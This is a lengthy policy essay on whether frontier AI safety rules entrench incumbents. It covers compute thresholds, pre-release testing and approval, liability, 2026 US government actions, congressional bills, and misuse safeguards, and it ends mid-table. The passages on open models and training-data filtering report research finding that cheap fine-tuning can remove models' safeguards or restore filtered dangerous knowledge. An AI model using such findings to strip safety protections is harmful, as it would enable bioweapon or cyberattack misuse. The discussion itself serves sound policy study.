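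*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several open questions about how much computing counts as training a model. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, and it is unclear whether that computing counts. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, so the same stretch of training might count once or twice. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, all the computing that runs it might count as training. States with identical thresholds could answer these questions differently, so a model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

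The biology lab is exempt under every measure, even if its model turns out to be the most dangerous of the four.

### Thresholds and cheaper computing

A fixed compute threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. By DeepSeek's published figures, the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. The run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on those figures and the usual rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter for each word fragment in the training data. At that price, 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $17 million in late 2024. If the price of computing halves every two years, the cost will be about $4 million by late 2028, which many start-ups could afford.

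Sacks objected on this basis in an October 17, 2026, post about a draft federal bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft treats models as frontier models if they were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the states' threshold. Sacks conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but said that as written it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

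Sacks has a point about the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would classify a model of that scale as frontier in late 2026. The hypothetical mid-sized firm, which the state laws exempt, would be at nine times the threshold.

But if the draft also exempts companies below a certain revenue or level of spending, a start-up could pass 10^25 FLOP and still avoid the main duties. People would then argue about where to set the financial line and which duties still apply below it. Without such an exemption, Sacks would be right that the bill's reach would grow every year without another vote in Congress.

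SB 1047 had a way to prevent this. It required a model to exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs, so it covered a newly trained model only if

computing used > the larger of 10^26 FLOP and $100 million ÷ price per FLOP

When a dollar buys 10^18 FLOP, the bill's computing and dollar limits are equivalent. If the price of computing then falls by three quarters, a developer can use up to 4 × 10^26 FLOP before the bill applies. The dollar limit also rose with inflation. But a model that is cheap to train isn't necessarily safe, and the bill would exempt a model with four times the computing that worried legislators in 2024 simply because chips had become cheaper.

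Better training methods make that weakness worse. Goldstein and Salib cite costs halving every eight months, which comes partly from cheaper chips and partly from methods that need less computing. If it all came from better methods, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take only 10^25 in a little over two years. A fixed threshold can therefore end up covering ordinary companies that buy more computing while missing dangerous models that need less.

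The threshold has to be updated, and who updates it also affects competition. SB 1047 would have had a state agency reset the compute figures every year, subject to approval by a nine-member board whose members could have no financial interest in a regulated company. SB 53 asks California's Department of Technology only to recommend changes, which take effect only if legislators enact them. An agency can act faster than legislators, who could leave the threshold out of date for years. But if incumbents capture the agency, they could press for a lower threshold that covers their challengers.

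### Small models that may be dangerous

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which is nearly the opposite of Sacks's complaint about the draft. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that such a law could give the public "a false sense of security" and that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also thought the bill was too strict on large models because it applied its standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

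Some evidence for his warning already existed. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Models like these do better when they use more computing to work out an answer, and a threshold for training doesn't count that computing.

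The enacted laws have the same gap, even for the biggest companies. OpenAI's revenue makes it a large developer, but its safety framework has to cover only its frontier models, meaning those above 10^26 FLOP. New York's original law also covered models that cost more than $5 million and that a developer had trained on a larger model's output to give them similar abilities, according to JD Supra. This technique, called distillation, is a common way to make a small model nearly as good as a big one. The amended law doesn't mention it. Restoring the provision would do little harm to challengers, because the original duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models.

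That provision would not have covered the hypothetical biology lab, which isn't large and doesn't use distillation. Lowering the compute threshold might not cover it either, because the state laws apply only to foundation models, which developers train on broad data for a wide range of tasks. A model trained only on genetic sequences could fall outside that definition at any size. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the lab's model would have exceeded it by a factor of ten.

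A narrow rule of this kind does not affect most start-ups, but it covers small biology companies and university researchers, who have the least money for compliance. There is also less evidence that specialized models are dangerous than there is for general models. The trials that measured how much AI helps novices tested chatbots, and it remains speculative whether a specialized model would help anyone make a weapon.

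California's legislators acknowledged the gap in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, although both exempt small models in much the same way. His warning applies less to a law that mainly requires disclosure, because such a law offers less assurance of safety.

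The gap will matter sooner for cyberattacks. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, so within a year a follower may release an open-weight model that can do what the best closed models do today. Exempting that follower preserves competition, but it also means the law doesn't cover a model with dangerous hacking ability.

### Regulating companies instead of models

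Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed an alternative to compute thresholds. The law would identify large AI developers by a characteristic of the company, then regulate all of those companies' risky activities. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to this year. The figure is only an illustration.

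They compare AI with banking and medicine. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. But a failure in a bank's own operations can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself. In their view, an AI company is more like the bank because it keeps changing its models and because some of the worst dangers don't lie in any one model. For example, a spy on the staff might steal the method for training a powerful system, or a company might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to check its safety work.

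Suppose the invented giant spends $10 billion a year on AI research, the start-up $1.2 billion of its investors' money, the mid-sized firm $400 million and the biology lab $4 million. The $1 billion test covers the giant and the start-up. This is stricter on the start-up than the enacted laws, which are based on revenue and so class the start-up as small. But the start-up can afford the duties, since a $5 million audit would take about 0.4% of its research budget. For a company funded by investors, research spending is therefore a better measure of ability to pay than revenue.

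The proposal also addresses Sacks's objection, because cheaper chips don't raise a start-up's spending to a billion dollars. Mid-sized firms would no longer have a reason to stop training at 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Once a company is covered, the law can also cover its small models, including any future model like o1-mini.

Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. They argue that this would be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier (five to ten in the United States, by their count), and that courts and regulators have long treated companies under common control as one. SB 53 already does something similar by counting affiliates' revenue.

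A spending test would also lead to disputes. Private companies don't have to publish their research budgets, and a firm near the threshold could relabel some of its research as product development. The sample definition covers work on models meant to reason at least as well as a typical person, and a company could deny having that aim. The dollar figure would also need updating, because the leading labs' budgets are growing so quickly that a threshold only they meet one year may cover many of their followers a few years later. Still, legislators can understand a budget more easily than a dispute over how to count FLOP.

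SB 53's main duties apply to companies that exceed a revenue threshold and have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. These duties extend to internal governance, security and the company's own use of its models. Before California adopted the law, Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this kind of combination as "a sensible, intermediate step." A next step would be to drop the compute requirement for companies that spend above a high threshold. This would cover large developers whose best models need less computing, without adding any small ones.

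The proposal does not solve Newsom's problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities might spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They write that strict controls on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They favor investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would help against hackers using any model and place no burden on small developers.

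## Would testing or government approval before release shut out challengers?

Exemptions spare most start-ups from safety rules, but a challenger that trains a very large model may still have to comply. How much the rules hold it back depends mostly on what it must do before customers can use the model.

### Four kinds of rule

The table ranks four kinds of rule by their likely effect on entry, starting with the lightest.

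| Rule | What a challenger must do | What it pays for | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency rule | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Staff time | Nothing |
| Liability after harm | Compensate people its model injures | Insurance, lawyers, possibly a ruinous judgment | Nothing |
| Mandatory third-party testing | Give an outside evaluator access to its models | The evaluator's fee, staff to assist | An available evaluator, if testing must come before release |
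| Pre-release approval | Satisfy the government that the model is safe | Testing, lawyers, running costs during the review | A decision, or a deadline for one |

The ranking is a judgment about typical versions of each rule. A quick approval process could do less harm to challengers than mandatory testing that only two evaluators in the country are qualified to do.

A transparency rule need not delay a model's release, since the company can publish its report the same day. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators moved toward such rules and away from liability after the fight over SB 1047.

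Testing costs more because outsiders have to study the model. Anthropic (2026) proposed one version in a June policy framework. Each covered developer would regularly hire at least one independent evaluator, who would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and publish a review. The developer would issue a new risk report at least every six months. Because the reviews follow these reports, a company wouldn't normally have to delay releasing a finished model until an evaluator was free.

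Finding an evaluator could be harder for a newcomer than paying one. Anthropic acknowledges that the field of independent evaluators isn't mature yet, and the largest labs could book most of the good ones. The framework suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund and assigning the best of them at random. If companies contributed to the fund in proportion to revenue, a start-up would avoid most of the cost.

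Approval adds a wait that the company can't control. Suppose a start-up with nothing else to sell spends $20 million a month and waits two months for a decision. The wait costs it $40 million, eight times as much as the $5 million audit in the earlier example. Anthropic would keep selling its existing models during such a wait. If every company waits equally long, the leaders don't pull further ahead, but the start-up is more likely to run out of money.

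Whether review before release would shut out challengers depends largely on what happens if the regulator does nothing. A licensing rule would keep the model unreleased until the regulator approved it, while a blocking power would let the company release it unless the government objected. OpenAI has proposed a compulsory evaluation with a deadline, after which the company could release the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that this requirement would be effective only if the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, had enough staff to keep up with every release. If the office were understaffed, a deadline would expose the public to the risk of models released without a full evaluation, whereas having no deadline would delay the companies waiting for review.

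### From Altman's license to Anthropic's draft

In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He wanted the rules to spare smaller companies and open-source projects. OpenAI openly advocated licenses at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but the political mood then turned against regulation. In 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

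In September 2025, the two senators who had led the 2023 hearing, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, proposed a bill that would require every developer above a compute threshold to submit its models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Companies that disobeyed would face penalties of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. At that rate, the penalties would add up to a year's revenue in 20 days for a start-up that brings in $20 million a year, and in almost 55 years for a company that brings in $20 billion.

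Under Amodei's June 2026 proposal, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), every model above a compute threshold would undergo third-party testing for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could block a model's release or reverse it. Amodei limited this power to the four risks and asked for protection against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

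Anthropic's framework lists several ways to provide that protection. Lawmakers could make the agency go to court for each remedy. They could let it act only on specific violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, rather than on its own view of the danger. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and a company could challenge its decisions through a fast court review. The FAA has more freedom, since it can ground an airplane on its own judgment.

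These limits would help a challenger whose rivals have friends in government. But one of the listed violations would let the agency act if the evaluator wasn't qualified enough or didn't have enough time. That could be unfair to a start-up that had no better evaluator to choose.

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 gives the government much less power than Amodei's comparison with the FAA suggests. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a ban would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving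 the model available.

The draft also lets evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the draft's language on overriding state laws and suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

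The provisions in this draft that alarm safety advocates would mostly help challengers. Inexpensive audits would keep the barrier to entry low, and so would making the government prove its case before it can stop a release. A company that wanted to shut out rivals would have reason to ask for demanding audits by a few approved firms. The draft does favor large companies in one respect, because Anthropic can afford to fight the government in court and a start-up may have to give in.

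### The "DMV for AI"

In August 2026, Sacks criticized the plan for an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle departments where Americans wait for driver's licenses. Kahn quotes his prediction that the regulator would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Sacks added that the queues would handicap the United States because China would not adopt the same constraints.

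Whether there would be long queues depends on how many models the agency has to review. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, in which submissions arrive at random and the agency reviews one at a time,

average time to a decision, in years = 1 ÷ (reviews the agency can finish in a year − models submitted in a year)

If an agency can finish 24 reviews a year, companies wait an average of one month for a result when they submit 12 models a year, three months when they submit 20, and a full year when they submit 23. Because delays grow faster as the agency nears its capacity, one that keeps up with a handful of labs could fall far behind after a few more companies cross the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs today. Sacks's prediction is therefore much more plausible for a rule with a low, fixed compute threshold than for one that covers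 only the leaders.

Kahn answers that other industries remain competitive despite safety rules. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, though he notes this has become less true since California passed SB 53. He writes that the car industry is somewhat concentrated, but not mainly because of regulation.

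Cars are weak evidence about approval, however, because American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards and sell them without waiting for permission. The regulator can order a recall later. Large passenger jets do need the FAA's approval, and two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make most of them. Amodei's regulatory model therefore comes from an industry with very few challengers. This doesn't prove Sacks right, because the enormous cost of designing a jet would keep most newcomers out even if no approval were needed.

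Kahn points out that China's rules on labeling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones, and that the United States won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on nuclear material. Since 2023, China has also made companies register public chatbots with its internet regulator before launch, although the regulator's main concern is political content.

Sacks has a stronger case on timing. In early December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the leading American models available to the public, so a two-month queue that applied only to American models would use up most of that lead. The delay would hurt sales more than research, because a lab could keep using the model internally to build the next one. A rule that also required approval for internal use would slow research too.

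### A regulator that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a body for AI like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokerages fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it. The AI body would begin with voluntary reviews before release, which could later become a condition of selling a model, according to Axios.

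Voluntary testing would spare challengers at first, but it would also give the largest labs time to shape the tests around their own methods before testing became compulsory. FINRA decides which brokerages may join, and a brokerage generally can't deal with the public without joining. An AI body with the same power could refuse a competitor of the companies that fund it. Brokerages can appeal a refusal to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and AI companies would need a similar right.

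Altman now favors a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The forum would certify countries and companies, and would use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. This could put pressure on a start-up that builds its products on a leading lab's model, because if it lost its certificate, it might also lose access to the model.

### Liability after harm

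Sacks would rather have the courts discipline AI companies. In September 2026 he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Anthropic's published framework states that complying with federal rules should not in itself give a company immunity or a presumption against liability under state law, so it does not propose the kind of process Sacks described.

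Liability has advantages for a challenger, which can release a model today and may never have to pay anything. But it deters small companies less than large ones. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. A company that can pay in full faces an expected cost of $1 million a year. A start-up with $50 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $50,000 a year and it has much less reason to spend money on safety. Even the largest company couldn't fully compensate the victims of an attack that killed a million people.

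Lawmakers could close this gap by making every developer buy insurance. The start-up's premium would then be at least $1 million, and an insurer that distrusted new companies could keep the start-up out of the market as effectively as a regulator. Liability can favor large companies even without an insurance requirement, because cautious customers may prefer a supplier that can cover their losses in a lawsuit.

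Lawmakers can also combine liability with other rules. From December 9, 2026, the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove that the maker was careless. That liability will apply alongside the EU's AI Act. In the United States, a House Democrat released a draft in October to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

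### What the federal government did in 2026

While Congress debated approval, the Trump administration began doing it informally. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the leading labs thought they needed to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps".

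An early draft of Trump's executive order would have required a 90-day government review before release, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, but the White House withdrew it on May 21. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* recounts that for several days Sacks, Elon Musk and others seemed to have stopped the order altogether.

Under the order Trump signed on June 2, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order explicitly does not create a licensing or preclearance system. Officials will use classified benchmarks to decide which models qualify, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026). Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) notes that the order gives no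 role to CAISI, the office with the most experience with such tests.

On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and a company can't easily check the nationality of people using a public chatbot. The controls forced both models out of public use. Six days later, four House members from both parties asked the department about its legal authority, technical evaluations and review process (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

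On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without explicit authority from Congress. The center, a liberal think tank very critical of Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

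In August the White House finished its framework for the voluntary reviews but did not publish it. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), a group of senators asked which officials would decide on releases and under what laws. In December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

### Does informal control favor companies with access to officials?

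So far the informal controls have restricted incumbents. While Anthropic's two models were unavailable, its customers had a reason to try a competitor's. Being a leading company did not protect Anthropic, which had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February. OpenAI cooperated and got clearance in 12 days, but its model may also have posed less risk, so two cases aren't enough to show that good relations explain the different outcomes.

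A challenger is at a disadvantage once its own model reaches the frontier, because it can't read the framework, try the classified benchmarks or tell investors how long a review will take. A start-up without a Washington office may not even know which officials to contact. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google know more because the White House invited them to review the framework, according to Enterprise DNA.

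Companies that build products on other firms' models could also lose out. Under the order, agencies help choose which partners get early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. A large software company chosen as a partner could have the new model weeks before a small competitor. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which a president holds back one company's model and approves a rival's because his family has invested in the rival.

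A written rule can give a challenger published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, so knowing the right official matters less. It doesn't guarantee fair treatment, since the Civil Aeronautics Board kept newcomers out while acting under a statute. But people could see what the board was doing, and Congress eventually stopped it.

### The three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals for frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by December 4, 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a challenger that sells nationwide would have to satisfy federal regulators as well as those in California, New York and Illinois.

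| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Approval required for every covered release? | No | Yes | No, but models must meet federal safety standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
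| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act is the lightest of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original version in July, but Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. The July version's duties varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would have created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to license the outside evaluators and given that official 180 days to write the licensing rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

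The discussion draft behind that bill demanded less of small companies than the state laws do. It covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, and its main duties began at $500 million. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would have had no duties as a frontier developer, however large its model. Under California's law, the same start-up would at least have to publish a short report.

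The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on December 3, is the only one of the three bills that would require approval before each release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Of the three, it would burden a challenger with a frontier model most at release, because both an evaluator and a government official must finish their work before the model can earn anything. The challenger might still prefer this to the present system if the law specified what the official was looking for.

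Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill overall. Government evaluators would test models before a company deployed them, even internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. On-site evaluators would disrupt a lab of 50 people more than they would disrupt Google. But if taxpayers paid for the evaluators, a challenger would not have to hire its own.

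The SAFE draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI capabilities, or the resources it uses to develop them, can grow. This could entrench incumbents more firmly than any audit. Suppose CAISI let every company triple its training compute each year, and the leader started with ten times as much as a challenger. If both grew at that rate, the leader would stay ten times ahead. A ceiling on each company's total compute would let the challenger catch up, as would a looser growth limit for smaller developers.

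The sponsors of MONITOR and SAFE describe their targets by how advanced the AI is. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to "the most advanced" development, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, refers to "frontier labs". A law that used only that test would treat a start-up with a very large model as strictly as SB 1047 would have. An exemption based on revenue or research spending would help such a start-up more here than under the state laws, because it would spare the company a wait of uncertain length as well as the paperwork.

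Under SAFE, the government could also halt a challenger's model before publishing the safety standards that the model was supposed to meet. Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary's power to halt models by emergency order would begin almost immediately.

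## Can bioweapon and cyberattack safeguards leave room for open models?

Open-weight models are the hardest case for anyone who fears both catastrophe and entrenchment. They are the main check on the leading labs' prices and power, because a customer who dislikes Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms can download a model that is a few months behind and run it on rented computers. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall copies they have downloaded.

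Eric Miller argued in the Washington Examiner in July 2026 that Amodei's plan to let the government block models that fail safety tests would suppress open models. He wrote that only well-funded companies could afford the testing, so smaller firms would have to leave the market, and businesses that relied on open models would end up buying access from a company such as Anthropic. He compared this to letting brand-name drug makers design an approval process too expensive for generics.

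Amodei answered this kind of criticism in his August exchange with Gavin Baker, saying rules can "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. He said the tests Anthropic has proposed to officials would help challengers because they are stricter for frontier models than for models behind the frontier.

The government could pay for testing, which would answer the easier part of Miller's objection, the cost. Deciding what the test should measure is harder. A lab that runs its model on its own servers can pass by showing that its filters stop dangerous requests. An open-weight developer with an equally capable model can't, because users can remove the filters. Even a free test could therefore block the open model and approve the closed one. Lighter tests for developers behind the frontier only postpone this problem. Amodei also supports testing open models as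 they approach the frontier, which is when they compete most seriously with the leaders.

### Seven safeguards compared

The ratings in this table are judgments. "Cost to competition" means the cost to competition among AI developers.

| Safeguard | Who must act | Protection | Cost to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | DNA suppliers and their customers | Potentially high against engineered viruses, none against cyberattack | None |
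| Faster software patching | Companies that make or run software | High where someone maintains the software | None |
| Removing dangerous training data | AI developers | Moderate, because skilled users can undo it | Low |
| Misuse filters on hosted models | Companies that run models for customers | Moderate, because some users get around them | Low, unless the law demands them on downloaded models |
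| Identity checks | Companies that run models for customers | Moderate | Low for hosted models |
| Weight security | Developers of closed models | High against theft, none after an open release | Moderate, but a ban on open models if it applies to every developer |
| Release only to vetted users | AI developers | High until a similar model is freely available | High |

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy the DNA. Under a screening rule, the supplier checks each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens or toxins and verifies the customer's identity. The check is the same whether the customer got help from Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook, and the rule places no duty on AI developers.

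The US government first issued guidance on screening in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A 2024 framework then made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework, and the White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

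NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, explains the new policy. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified;
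- verify customers and report flagged orders to federal authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the older system relied mainly on suppliers' own word that they were screening.

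The new policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. A supplier that sells only to them isn't required to screen, and a would-be bioterrorist is unlikely to have federal funding. Bipartisan bills in both chambers of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close the gap. NTI wants Congress to combine them into a single law that covers every supplier.

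According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for mandatory screening. AI companies can easily support this rule because it binds another industry, but it also costs their challengers nothing.

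Gene synthesis screening moves the risk of entrenchment to the DNA industry instead. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that companies that meet US security standards would "gain a competitive advantage". *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the challenges for screening policy. It recommends expanding the industry of outside screening companies, which could help small DNA makers, since paying per screened order is easier than building a screening system.

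### Faster patching

Patching, like DNA screening, works no matter which model the attacker used, and the NCSC's findings suggest that basic precautions would stop most current attacks. A legal duty to patch quickly would fall on the companies that make or run software.

AI developers can help by supplying tools. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5 to more corporate security teams to scan for vulnerabilities. A person must review the results, so the pace depends on staff as well as the model. If a scan finds 1,000 flaws and a team can check and fix 50 a week, the last flaw stays open for 20 weeks. Old equipment in a hospital or a water plant may never get a patch. The government could speed up the work by paying the people who maintain widely used free software, many of whom are volunteers.

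### Removing dangerous training data

A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for users to draw out. This matters most for open models, because users can easily remove other protections. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, undid protections added after the main training.

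O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents about biology that could help with both medicine and weapons. The strictest filter removed any document with two or more terms from a blocklist, which eliminated 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A more selective filter sent the flagged documents to a small AI model to check again, and used less than 1% as much computation as training.

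The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological threats and about as well as before on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times what the best protections added after training withstood.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a fine-tuning run of this length costs about $50 in rented computing. An attacker also needs the missing data and some skill in machine learning, so the filter is a bigger obstacle for a novice than for a trained team. But only one skilled person has to do the work, because anyone can then download the altered model.

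Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran their own experiment on protein models, the kind of small, specialized model that Governor Newsom warned about in his veto. They trained models of five sizes, with and without data on viral proteins. In one test, which involved predicting how a mutation affects a protein, the models trained without viral data improved with size only 36% as much as the others on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. However, fine-tuning on the missing viral data restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The experiment measured skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

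Two other experiments, both of which used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, suggest that developers can make the removal more thorough:

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. Their largest model ended up about as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a 30-fold cut.
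- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the data and also trained the model to be worse at medicine. Bringing it up to an unfiltered model's level then took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing a filter alone.

If that factor of 20 applied to the $50 attack, the price would rise to $1,000, which would not stop a serious group. But Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery costs more in larger models, and none of these experiments used a model with more than 7 billion parameters. The largest open models have trillions, so the method might work better on them.

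Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well. The researchers note that this may add little danger if the user could have found and read the passage without the model.

Filtering costs a challenger little. It takes less than 1% of training computation, which would have added less than $56,000 to the cost of DeepSeek V3's final training run. The larger cost may be lost customers, since a model trained on little virology is less useful to a vaccine company. Developers would also have to retrain finished models to get the full benefit, so a filtering requirement would do less damage if it applied only to new models.

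### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
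|---|---|
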